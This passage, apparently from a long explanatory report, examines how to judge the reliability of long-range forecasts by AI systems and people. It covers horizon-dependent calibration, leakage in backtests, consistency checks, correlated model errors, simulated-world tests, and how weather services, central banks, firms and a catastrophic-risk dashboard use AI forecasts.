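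The evidence is also limited in other ways. Of the 42 nuclear questions at 25 years, five resolved "yes", and these covered only three countries (India once, Pakistan and North Korea twice each). The researchers chose slow-changing subjects to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of success, and they describe the period as placid. A single event could also have changed the ranking. In 1997 the nuclear specialists gave an average probability of 5% to a nuclear war within ten years, while the other forecasters gave 13%. The specialists scored better because there was no war. If there had been one, they would have scored 0.85 on the war questions and the others 0.73, where lower is better.

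Most forecasters also raised their probabilities too little for longer horizons. Someone who gave 20% for five years should have given about 36% for ten years and 67% for 25 if the risk stayed constant, but most people who gave at least 10% for five years gave less for the longer horizons than a constant risk implies. A language model can do this arithmetic easily, but it still has to estimate the yearly risk and predict whether it will stay constant.

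The most direct test of whether short-run accuracy is related to long-run judgment is the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In it, 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered questions about threats to humanity, some due to resolve within a few years and others in 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results for the first 38 of the 172 questions to resolve. The correlations between forecasters' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of the long-run risks were all close to zero, so the more accurate forecasters were about as worried as the rest.

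This means that a reader couldn't use the short record to choose between the optimists and the pessimists about 2100. That conclusion is tentative, because 38 questions measure each person's skill only roughly, and this noise pushes correlations towards zero. The result also doesn't show that the accurate forecasters are wrong about 2100, since nobody knows the outcomes yet.

The tournament also supports the worry about "no change". Individual forecasters, including the superforecasters, failed to beat either a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. The median forecast of the whole group did much better than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that it beat "no change", but it didn't beat the extended trend. The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030.

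### What machine forecasts show by horizon

The clearest warning about machine forecasts comes from tests of time-series foundation models. *Beyond Accuracy* (Adler, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested five of them on six datasets, from heart rates to patents. The models were well calibrated at short range, meaning about 80% of outcomes fell inside their 80% ranges. On some datasets, they stayed well calibrated up to 64 steps ahead.

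Many of these models can predict only a limited number of steps at once. To go further, a model uses its own forecasts as data, as the AI weather models do. Every model that worked this way was overconfident in long forecasts, and the overconfidence tended to be worse when the model predicted shorter blocks at a time. With one method and short blocks, the share of outcomes that fell outside the stated ranges was often at least 15 percentage points too high. Two models that could predict the whole range directly were not significantly overconfident.

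The overconfidence arises because the model uses its own guesses as if they were observed data. Suppose each block adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. After four blocks, the total error has a standard deviation of 2. If the model's range leaves out the uncertainty from earlier blocks, it will still be based on a standard deviation of 1, and the "80%" range will contain the outcome only 48% of the time. Adler and colleagues found that carrying many possible paths forward, instead of one, reduced the overconfidence.

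"Long" here means many steps, each of which may be an hour or a day. Only the patent data came in monthly steps, and every model was overconfident on it, including the two older methods the researchers used for comparison. This is only one dataset, but its timescale is the closest to the one officials work on.

Other tests are more encouraging about stability. *Time-Series Foundation Models for ISP Traffic Forecasting* (2025) reports that a pretrained model called TTM stayed accurate from 96 to 720 steps ahead on internet traffic data, but at ten minutes per step, 720 steps is only five days. *Toto 2.0* (2026) describes a test on artificial wave patterns, up to 8,192 steps ahead. The smallest version of the model collapsed into flat or noisy lines, while the two largest kept the pattern going. The test shows that large models can continue a regular pattern for many steps, but it wasn't designed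 to show what they do when the pattern changes, which is the main danger over twenty years.

Fewer studies report LLM forecasters' accuracy by horizon, and their results don't agree. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) groups forecasts on prediction-market questions by how long before the outcome a model made them. Accuracy generally improved as the outcome approached, for both models and markets. Some models beat the market at longer lead times, but the market did better near the outcome because it absorbed news faster. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that models' accuracy fell gradually over the months its test questions covered. This is consistent with forecasts getting worse as events get further from a model's training data, though the later months also had fewer questions.

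The most useful result for an official choosing between systems is in *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026). The researchers trained two language models to forecast stock prices and compared them with GLM-5.3, a general-purpose model.

| Model | Short horizons | Long horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller trained model | 49.3 | 43.7 |
| Larger trained model | 56.4 | 52.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 48.9 | 57.4 |

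GLM-5.3 came last at short horizons and first at long ones. The ECB's inflation model did better than professional forecasters at the shorter horizon and worse at the longer one. A ranking at one horizon can therefore be wrong at another, even when both are well short of a decade. Neither result means that long-range accuracy always falls.

### The misses on AI progress

The best-known recent forecasting failure concerns AI itself. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. The Millennium Problems are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize. In September, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow.

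A single miss of this kind proves little. One in twenty of the events that a perfectly calibrated forecaster rates at 5% will happen, and people write about that one and ignore the other nineteen. The miss should still shift opinion somewhat. A 50% forecast gives the event ten times the probability that a 5% forecast does, so someone who had thought the 5% view nine times as credible as a rival 50% view should now consider the two about equally credible.

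This miss was one of many, though. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. He had expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 40% a year early and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they passed $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054. Todd had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

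Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitics, were among the least accurate on AI. Subject experts did better but still underestimated the pace of progress, and the leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. The 2022 tournament had a similar result. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, while experts gave them 24.6%. However, Todd notes that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic growth by now.

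The superforecasters' repeated misses in the 2022 tournament are much weaker evidence of bad calibration than their number suggests, because one cause, faster progress than expected, could have produced all four. The forecasters gave the four AI outcomes chances of 9.3%, 7.2%, 20.1% and 2.3%. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of all four would be about 3 in 100,000, and we could be nearly certain that the forecasters were badly calibrated. At the other extreme, if the other three outcomes always happened whenever the least likely one did, the chance of all four would be 2.3%. The true chance lies somewhere between these two figures.

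Todd traces many of his own errors to a single judgment. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. This was a reasonable way to treat a possible structural break, but the new trend continued, so these forecasts all erred in the same direction.

The 5% forecast also covered only a few months, so it isn't direct evidence of how accuracy declines over years. It does show that excellent general forecasters, human and machine, can be wrong together when a field is changing quickly, even at the horizon where they are most accurate. These forecasters had underestimated AI progress year after year, so I doubt, as others do, that bad luck fully explains the miss. Still, they may just have been unlucky, and Alexander reports that some experts see no special problem here.

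### How many forecasts a long record would need

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (September 2026) introduced a public dashboard on which leading language models forecast catastrophic risks. The institute cites the models' near-superforecaster accuracy as a reason to pay attention to them. For comparison, it gives experts' estimates that a catastrophe involving AI has a 0.3% chance of happening by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2050.

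Suppose a system gives 2% to many different long-range disasters, and the true rate is 4%. The mistake matters, because the expected losses are twice what the forecast implies. We want a test that wrongly accuses an accurate system only 5% of the time and catches the error 80% of the time. On the normal curve these requirements correspond to the values 1.645 and 0.842, and the number of resolved questions needed is

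*n* = [(1.645 × √(0.02 × 0.98) + 0.842 × √(0.04 × 0.96)) / (0.04 − 0.02)]² ≈ 390.

With 390 questions, we would expect about 8 disasters if the system were right and about 16 if the true rate were 4%. Thirteen or more would be good reason to suspect that the system's forecasts are too low.

ForecastBench releases 500 questions every two weeks, more than the 390 needed, but the calculation assumes independent questions, and those about the same twenty years are correlated. A long recession or a major war would affect hundreds of them at once. If the outcomes of any two questions have a correlation of *r*, then *n* questions provide only about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.05, 390 questions are equivalent to 390 / 20.45, or about 19, independent ones.

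Nineteen questions are too few to distinguish a true disaster rate of 2% from one of 4%, because the most likely number of disasters is zero at either rate. By the same formula, the 42 nuclear questions that Tetlock and colleagues scored would be equivalent to about 14 independent ones, and probably fewer, since many of the same countries appear twice.

Asking more questions hardly helps, because the formula approaches 1/*r* as *n* grows. At a correlation of 0.05, even a million questions are worth no more than 20 independent ones. The official would need forecasts whose outcomes don't share the same shocks. The surest way to get them is to use separate periods, but two separate twenty-year periods take forty years.

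## What can stand in for a long track record?

Nothing yet fully replaces a long track record, but several tests can expose a bad forecaster much sooner. The official with the reservoir could test the system on past events, check whether its forecasts are consistent with one another, compare them with other forecasters' answers, watch for early signs of whether they are coming true, or test the system in a simulated world. These tests are better at revealing faults than at establishing reliability.

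### Backtests

In a twenty-year backtest, evaluators give a system the information available in 2006, ask it about 2026, and score the answers today. This is hard to do fairly with a current language model because its training data already covers those twenty years.

Suppose a developer asks a model, as if it were 2006, whether a large American bank will fail by 2010. The model's training text includes thousands of articles about the financial crisis. These articles associate those years with failing banks, which pushes the model's probability towards the right answer even if none of them contains the question. The model's good score then partly measures memory. Xu and colleagues call this parametric leakage, because the information is in the model's parameters, the numbers set during training. In feature leakage, later information enters through the inputs, such as a web page with the wrong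 date.

A small leak can distort a score badly. Suppose a model would forecast 40% without leaked information, and the event happens. Its Brier score would be 0.36. If leaked information moves the forecast halfway to the outcome, to 70%, the score falls to 0.09, a quarter of what it was. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) derives the general rule that moving a forecast a fraction *w* of the way to the outcome cuts its squared error by a fraction *w*(2 − *w*).

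Search tools also leak information about later events, even when the developer restricts them to old pages. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the pandemic. The search engine seemed to rank old pages by what became important later.

The choice of questions in a backtest can reveal their answers. Paleka and colleagues imagine a 2025 backtest that asks a question from 2021: whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A forecaster who knows that the question has resolved can infer that the answer is "no", because nobody could have confirmed a "yes" before 2026. When a question asks whether something will happen by a distant date, an early resolution reveals that the answer is "yes", as with ForecastBench's question about Mars. At least 3.8% of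 one published set of test questions had resolved early in this way.

Many researchers tell the model to ignore what it knows about later events. Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), two Bank of Russia economists, tested whether this works in *Fake Date Tests*. They gave three language models the US interest rate, inflation and growth for a past date and asked for a forecast one year ahead. They told the models to use no other knowledge from the three years before that date or from any time after it. They then repeated the request with the same figures but gave the date as February 2030. A model that followed the instructions should give much the same forecasts both times.

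The test covered 80 quarterly dates from 2005 to 2025, with 100 forecasts for each version of each request. All three models (Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1) failed on all three economic variables. The gaps were largest around the financial crisis and the pandemic. The models mostly identified the start of a recession when given the November 2008 figures with their real date, but put more emphasis on inflation risks when the same figures were dated 2030.

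The models' explanations were an unreliable sign of the problem. Kimi-K2's often included events that the instructions had ruled out. DeepSeek-V3.1's often seemed to follow from the figures alone, and looked suspicious only in the comparison with the fake date.

A model could also fail this test because it reacts to the date itself for some harmless reason. Eliseev and Seleznev checked for this by trying other future dates, and the forecasts usually changed much less. More seriously, a model could fail by using knowledge from 2007, which a real forecaster in 2008 would have had. In a second test they allowed knowledge up to the forecast date, and the models failed again, but this test can't separate background knowledge of 2008 from knowledge of what came next. The results show that telling a model to forget doesn't work, but not how much better a backtest looks as a result.

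Another common check compares a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie show that this is unreliable. Four of the five leading models they checked appeared to have leakage on questions that had all resolved after the models' cutoffs, probably because training data legitimately contains more information relevant to events close to the cutoff. Better checks compare the model with a similar one that has an earlier cutoff, or look for a sudden jump in error at the cutoff. With these methods, Zhang and Stadie found no significant leakage in five models that the common check had flagged.

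So developers can make some short backtests usable. But for a twenty-year backtest, they would need a model trained on nothing written after 2006. A few such models exist. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on historical Polish texts, describes ChronoGPT, a family of models with one version for each year from 1999 to 2024, each trained only on text available by that year. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a larger model trained only on text from before 1931.

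It is too early to read much into talkie's long-range forecasts. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports the model predicting that a second world war is unlikely and describing 2026 as a world of steamships and railways. Its developers also measured how surprising short descriptions of historical events were to the model. Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts* quotes them as reporting that surprise rose after the training cutoff, especially for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This is suggestive, but measuring surprise at a description isn't the same as scoring a forecast, and the developers say they are still working on better tests of how forecasting performance declines as the horizon lengthens.

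These models are also far weaker than current ones. On knowledge questions in *Chronologic* (2026), two versions of talkie scored 20 and 23, while Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98. If talkie forecasts badly, the cause may be its weakness rather than the long horizon. Old text collections can also contain later material, so these models need their own leakage checks. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for leakage using 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. Even a clean backtest from 2006 to 2026 would cover only one twenty-year period, in which the same shocks affect many outcomes, so few of the outcomes scored would be independent.

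### Consistency checks

Institutions can check whether long-range forecasts contradict each other without waiting for the outcomes. If a model gives an event a 6% chance of happening by 2050 and a 4% chance by 2100, at least one figure must be wrong, because anything that happens by 2050 has also happened by 2100.

A trader could profit from the mistake by buying a ticket for 4 cents that pays $1 if the event happens by 2100, and selling one for 6 cents that pays $1 if it happens by 2050. The trader keeps the 2-cent difference whatever happens. If the event happens by 2050, the two payments cancel out, and if it happens between 2050 and 2100, the trader gains another dollar.

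Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use a guaranteed profit of this kind to measure how badly forecasts contradict each other. They tested language models on ten rules, and one of the most useful covers conditional forecasts. For example, the chance of a dry decade, multiplied by the chance of a shortage given a dry decade, must equal the chance of both. Models that broke this rule less also forecast better. The correlation between the size of the violations and the Brier score was 0.92 on one set of questions and 0.71 on another.

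Other rules were much less informative. One is that the chances of an event happening and not happening must add up to 100%. On one set of questions, the models that broke this rule less were, if anything, slightly worse forecasters. The researchers point out that better models tend to be more consistent and more accurate, which explains part of the correlation.

A consistent model can still be badly wrong. Forecasts of 6% by 2050 and 15% by 2100 pass the check, but so do 0.6% and 1.5%, or 60% and 90%. When the researchers adjusted a model's forecasts to remove contradictions, the forecasts became more consistent on the targeted rules but not reliably more accurate. A developer who trains a system to pass these checks may therefore make them useless as evidence of accuracy.

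The study includes 3,000 checks built from 900 questions that resolve by the end of 2028. Once those questions resolve, researchers could test whether consistency in 2024 was associated with accuracy over about four years, which is still far short of twenty years.

### Agreement between forecasters

When nobody can score a forecast against the outcome, one alternative is to score it against other people's forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute lists methods "to incentivize truthful long-run forecasts" among its work, and reciprocal scoring is a method of this type. The organisers divide forecasters into panels that can't communicate. Each person predicts another panel's median answer, and closer predictions score better. Someone who expects the other panel to research the question well should do the same research, because that is usually the best way to predict the panel's answer.

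The method rewards effort immediately, but it also rewards conformity. Suppose a hydrologist knows of a fault in the region's main aquifer and puts the chance of a shortage at 20%. If she expects the other panel to miss the fault and say 6%, she will score best by saying 6% too. The problem is worse with language models, because two panels of copies of the same model would agree almost perfectly, whether or not they were right.

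Models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 questions that had already resolved. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people.

The formula for correlated questions also works for correlated forecasters. Four models with a correlation of 0.77 provide as much evidence as 4 / (1 + 3 × 0.77), or about 1.2, independent ones. Four people with a correlation of 0.2 provide as much as 2.5 independent people. If the official gets a forecast of about 6% from each of four language models, that is only slightly better evidence than the same forecast from one.

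The 1.2 figure may be too low because some of the correlation comes from the events themselves. Two forecasters who give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads will make identical errors on every toss, even if they worked independently. But all three models in Spiro's study also overestimated the probability of "yes", and averaging can't remove a bias they all share.

Newer models provide similar evidence. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, looked for the best combination of five forecasts on 113 questions. Leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, on a scale where perfect foresight earns 100, because the two were nearly interchangeable. Leaving out Grok 4 lowered it by about 1.7 points, although Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model on its own. An official who wants a second opinion should therefore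 look for a forecaster that makes different mistakes, even if it is slightly less accurate.

The problem may grow as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors on multiple-choice tests, even when they came from different companies. The problem also affects other kinds of models. According to *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025), combining 28 COVID-19 models improved accuracy by 34%, but would have improved it by 97% if their errors had been independent and unbiased.

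Disagreement between models is more informative than agreement. If one model gives the official 2% and another gives 40%, at least one is far from the truth, and reading their reasons may show which assumption explains the difference.

### Early indicators

A twenty-year forecast usually rests on claims that someone can check within one to three years. For example, the official's 6% might depend on water use per person continuing to fall, and the region will know its 2028 water use by 2029. A correct early prediction supports the twenty-year forecast only if the view behind that forecast made the early result more likely than rival views did.

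Suppose the official finds two views equally credible. On the first, water use keeps falling and the chance of a shortage by 2046 is 6%. On the second, the fall is nearly over and the chance is 40%. The official's overall estimate is the average, 23%. The chance that the region will use less water in 2028 than in 2026 is 80% on the first view and 40% on the second.

If water use falls, the odds become 2 to 1 in favour of the first view, and the overall estimate drops to about 17%. If it doesn't, the odds become 3 to 1 against the first view, and the estimate rises to 31.5%. A fall changes the estimate only modestly because it was also possible under the second view. A correct forecast that the region will still have a water company in 2028 would not change the estimate, since both views predict it.

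To look for good indicators, the official can ask the AI system for the chance of a shortage if water use falls by 2028 and the chance if it doesn't. According to FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, if two such forecasts are nearly identical, the condition has no bearing on the outcome. The two forecasts, weighted by how likely each condition is, should also average to today's forecast. Here, water use has a 60% chance of falling, and 0.6 × 17.3% + 0.4 × 31.5% is about 23%, which matches the original forecast. But these conditional forecasts come from the same untested system, so the official should also ask the region's engineers.

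A forecast's early successes are weak evidence about causes that act later. If a large new factory could open in 2035, falling household use in 2028 is almost no evidence about whether it will. Successes are also easy to pick out afterwards, so the official should write down the indicators, and their probabilities under each view, before the results arrive.

### Simulated worlds

A computer can play out decades of a simulated world in minutes and then repeat the simulation. In *Freeciv*, the game the Forecasting Research Institute uses, several civilisations compete for land and technology. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) paused a game at turn 60, gave a language model a written report on it, and asked what would happen up to 210 turns later. In a small pilot, they also asked what would follow from a single change, such as an extra 500 gold in a civilisation's treasury.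 Replaying the game many times with and without the gold would show how much of the difference in outcomes came from the gold and how much from luck.

Replays also improve the scoring. In the real world, bad luck can give even a perfectly judged forecast a poor Brier score. In a larger study also called *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) replayed each of eight *Freeciv* games 1,000 times from turn 60. If an event happened in 300 replays, a forecast of 30% counted as perfect.

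None of the 24 language models beat the base rate from the other games on *Freeciv* questions with true probabilities between 5% and 95%. When the models gave ranges for quantities, their errors more than doubled between turn 90 and turn 210, and ranges that should have held 90% of outcomes held only 22% to 77%. When the researchers revealed something that would happen later in the game, the models usually adjusted their forecasts in the right direction but by the wrong amount, so on average the forecasts got no better.

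The comparison is somewhat harsh on the models, because the base rate drew on other games that they never saw, and the replays started from the full state of the game, while the models had only a summary. The researchers also used the lowest reasoning setting where they could. In a simpler city-building game, 17 of the 24 models beat the base rate.

At least one of the faults also appears in real data. Outcomes should exceed the 75th percentile of well-calibrated forecasts no more than a quarter of the time. In *Freeciv*, outcomes exceeded the models' 75th percentile 56% of the time at 150 turns ahead. When models forecast American measles outbreaks from historical records, cases exceeded it 82% of the time at 20 weeks ahead.

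It is too early to use *Freeciv* to choose between models. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) found that more capable models gave better ranges at short horizons but worse ones at long horizons. The larger study found that more capable models did better at every horizon. Its result deserves more weight because it used 1,000 replays of each game, compared with one in the earlier work, but the reversal shows how much the results depend on the test's design.

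*Freeciv* also has fixed rules and computer-controlled players that don't adapt as people do. Alexander argues that the game may still show how much harder conditional and causal forecasts are than ordinary ones, even though the real world is harder to predict. No one has yet tested whether skill learned in simulations carries over to real forecasts.

### Which substitutes can rule out the most

The table ranks the substitutes by how much a bad result would rule out about a system's twenty-year forecasts.

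| Substitute | What a bad result rules out or makes unlikely | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Backtest with a model trained only on old text | That the model could forecast a real twenty-year period | Whether a stronger model would do better, or the next twenty years will be similar |
| Early indicators | The view of the world behind a particular forecast | Causes that act only later |
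| Simulated worlds | That the system gives sound ranges and conditional forecasts at long horizons in general | Whether the skill carries over to the real world |
| Consistency checks | That all the forecasts in a contradictory set are right | Errors that don't contradict each other |
| Agreement between models | That all the models are right | Mistakes that they share |

The first row isn't possible for today's leading models, because all of them have read about the past twenty years. An ordinary backtest can still help rule out poor forecasters. Leaked information about outcomes usually improves scores, so a system that scores badly even with it is probably a poor forecaster, but a good score could come from skill or memory.

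Consistency checks rank low, but the official should start with them because they take minutes and a contradiction proves there is a mistake. Early indicators take one to three years, so they can inform the decision only if the official can postpone part of it, for example by buying the land now and deciding on the dam in 2029.

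## Which institutions already use AI forecasts, and how far ahead?

Weather services, central banks and firms mostly use AI forecasts for the next few days to months, so they soon find out how accurate the forecasts were. The clearest exception is a public dashboard of AI forecasts about catastrophic risk. Its forecasts extend as far as 2100, and none has reached the date when it can be checked.

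The uses also differ in whether the forecast informs a decision or triggers one. Most forecasts only inform a decision. A person reads them alongside other evidence, may ignore them, and has a chance to catch mistakes. In a few cases, software or a fixed rule turns the forecast into an order or a purchase, and people may first learn of a mistake from the losses.

### Weather services

The AI ensemble at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts produces about 1,460 forecasts a year. Each covers fifteen days, so anyone can soon compare it with the actual weather. The centre supplies the forecasts to national weather services, whose forecasters also see the physics-based model's forecasts and decide what to tell the public.

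The 1,460 tests aren't independent, because forecasts made on the same day mostly describe the same storms. But a year contains 24 separate fifteen-day periods, and the weather in Portugal has little to do with the weather in Japan, so one year still provides hundreds of nearly independent tests. The official with the reservoir would have to wait 480 years for 24 separate twenty-year periods.

The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) put its own global AI models into operation in December 2025. The main one forecasts 16 days ahead and, according to NOAA, needs about 0.3% of the computing power of its conventional model. NOAA also announced that the first version was worse at forecasting the strength of tropical cyclones, so forecasters can use other sources for that. It kept the conventional model running, and one of its new products combines 31 AI forecasts with 31 conventional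 ones.

India's monsoon forecasts are harder to check. In 2025 the agriculture ministry texted about 38 million farmers up to four weeks ahead to tell them when the rains were likely to begin in their area. The forecasts combined historical rainfall records with two AI weather models, one from Google and one from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The ministry leaves each farmer to decide when to sow. Farmers who sow after a false start to the rains can lose their seed, and waiting too long shortens the growing season.

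The monsoon arrives once a year, so each district supplies one result a year. The districts also share the same monsoon. If their results had a correlation of 0.5, a thousand districts would provide only about as much evidence as two independent ones, by the formula for correlated questions. Researchers can make up for some of this with backtests, which work better for weather than for politics. They can train a weather model on data up to some year and test it on later seasons, and the training data won't include news reports of how those seasons turned out.

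### Central banks

The Czech National Bank uses machine learning for "nowcasts", which estimate economic growth in the current quarter before the official figures come out. Its governor presented the results in a lecture at Kyoto University, *AI forecasts GDP as well as economists*. According to EconoTimes' *Czech central bank AI matches economists in GDP forecasts* (2026), the model uses dozens of early indicators, such as electricity consumption and truck traffic. It is a random forest that combines 1,000 simple models, each trained on a random part of the data.

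Since 2023 the bank has given its economists and this forest the same data on the same day and compared their forecasts. The economists could use all the bank's models and their own judgment, while the forest ran without human help. The economists' average error was 0.21 percentage points, and the forest's was 0.22.

This is good evidence, because both sides forecast before anyone knew the outcome. But at most fifteen quarters had official figures by November 2026. If the gap between the two errors typically varies by 0.1 points from quarter to quarter, the average gap over fifteen quarters would have a standard error of 0.1/√15, or about 0.026, more than twice the observed gap of 0.01. So the comparison can't show which side is better. It also includes no shock like the pandemic, when a person who reads the news might notice something missing from the indicators.

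The governor expects the machine to overtake the economists soon, but said that for now "The judge remains human." The nowcast informs the bank's board, which sets interest rates. Because rates take a year or more to have their full effect on inflation, the board also needs to know where the economy is heading. The average error of 0.22 points for the current quarter can't be used to estimate the error of a forecast for a year ahead.

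The European Central Bank's inflation model forecasts further ahead, up to a year, but has an advantage over professional forecasters only at shorter ranges. Its forecasts inform the bank's Governing Council, which sets interest rates.

Some of the Bank of Japan's uses of AI are further removed from the decision. Slides by Nakamura describe AI agents, one for each financial market, that draft market reports from prices and news. The bank's economists then edit the drafts. The bank also experiments with simulated surveys, in which a language model answers questions about prices as a member of the public, such as a man in his sixties living in the Kinki region in November 2024.

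A survey of simulated respondents would be much cheaper than a real one, but it is open to the same leakage as a backtest. If the simulated respondents for November 2024 predict the inflation that followed because the model was trained on later data, the survey will look better than it is.

Other central banks are likely to follow. *AI readiness in central banks* (Cova, 2026), a report from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), describes significant interest in AI across a wide range of central banks' activities. The BIS has also published *BISTRO*, which presents a general-purpose model for forecasting economic data. A central bank that adopts such a model will still need to test its accuracy on its own country's data, at the horizons it cares about.

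### Firms

Firms come closer to letting forecasts trigger action. A shop's software can order stock based on a sales forecast without human review. This is fairly safe when the horizon is short and each order is small, because the shop can correct a bad order within weeks. A yearly contract with a supplier is harder to correct, so the forecast behind it needs a longer test, like the 52-week one that Iyer and Dabbeeru added.

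Investment firms also act on AI forecasts. In 2024, Bridgewater, whose forecasting system Alur and colleagues tested against a prediction market, opened a fund with about $2 billion that bases its trades mainly on machine learning.

Smaller companies report very high returns. According to Astral Codex Ten, a founder at a conference in June 2026 said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. Another said his company was beating the stock market by 25% with a market-neutral portfolio, one designed so that its returns don't depend on whether the market rises or falls.

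The author believes these founders but says the stock-market result could be luck. Turning $35 into $2 million in seven months requires multiplying the money almost fivefold a month on average. That normally means repeatedly betting a large share of it, and most people who do this go broke. Those who went broke had less reason to talk about it at the conference. Even if the forecasts were that good, the profit would be evidence only for forecasts up to seven months ahead.

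The American property website Zillow lost heavily on forecasts only a few months ahead. In 2018 it began buying homes to renovate and resell, so it had to predict what each home would sell for several months later. In 2021 it started using its automated valuation, the Zestimate, as its opening cash offer for some homes, which brought the forecast close to triggering the purchase. That November it announced that it would close the business and cut about 25% of its staff. It had written down the value of its homes by $304 million in one quarter, because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the unpredictability of house prices.

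By 2021, Zillow had been reselling homes for three years and had plenty of forecasts whose outcomes were known. The trouble was that many of them came from calmer markets than that of 2021, when prices first rose unusually fast and then slowed.

Acting on forecasts is also risky when other people can choose whether to accept the resulting offers. Suppose a firm offers to buy homes at its own valuations, which are right on average but have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5%. If owners know what their homes are worth and sell only when the offer is too high, the firm will overpay by an average of about 4% on the homes it buys. Nobody outside Zillow can say how much of its loss came from this. A firm that acts on forecasts should score the ones it acted on separately from the rest.

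### Catastrophic risk

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes its dashboard of catastrophic risk forecasts, which language models produce every week. Each model chooses its own web searches and submits probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources.

The institute uses the four eligible models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. It allows only one model from each family. At the launch in September 2026, the four were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. The headline figure is the median of their forecasts, which is the average of the middle two.

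The main question in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) is how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. For comparison, the institute put a similar question to a panel of human experts in May and June 2026. The report also gives the experts' answers for two imagined futures, a slow one in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant and a rapid one in which it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks.

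| By the end of | AIRO | Experts | Experts, if AI progress is slow | Experts, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% | 2% | 10% |

For 2050, the models' figure is three times the experts'. Most of this gap could come from different expectations about how fast AI will progress, since the experts' figure rises to 5% if they assume rapid progress. Todd found that experts have been underestimating the pace, which is some reason to assume rapid progress, but not to think the experts are wrong about how deadly it would be.

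The four forecasts for 2050 had a median of 6% but ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The middle two must average 6%, so both lie between 4.5% and 7.5%. Three of the forecasts are therefore fairly close together and Opus 5's is far below them, but the median would still be 6% if Opus 5 had forecast 0.1%.

The headline median can also change when nothing in the world has. If a new model replaced GPT-6 Astra and gave 2%, the median would fall from 6% to somewhere between 3.25% and 4%. The leading AI companies release new models often, so anyone who sees the reported risk jump or fall should first check whether the list of models has changed.

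The four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, also provide less evidence than four independent forecasters would if their errors are correlated. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) found close agreement among 241 language models asked for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The question set no deadline, and the models could not search the web. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. Among 1,321 AI researchers who answered the same question, the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%.

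The models' answers differ from one another far less than those of the people whose writing they were trained on. 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments and plausibly reflect an average of what people have written. AIRO's models can search the web and find the institute's own expert survey, so the models and the experts may not be separate sources of evidence either.

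Kauk also found that the same model gives different answers when asked the same question again. Differences between repeated runs made up nearly half of the variation in single answers. Averaging five runs removed most of this noise. A small weekly change on a dashboard like AIRO may therefore be noise, unless each figure is an average of several runs.

The institute is fairly modest about what AIRO can do. It calls automated forecasting a "supplement" to asking people, and says the models' record on ForecastBench gives "some basis" for thinking that AI forecasting may now be the state of the art. It says its forecasts of how policies would change the risks are preliminary. It also warns that its forecasts of smaller harms are not forecasts of deaths alone, because economic damage counts too. One threshold, for example, is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damages.

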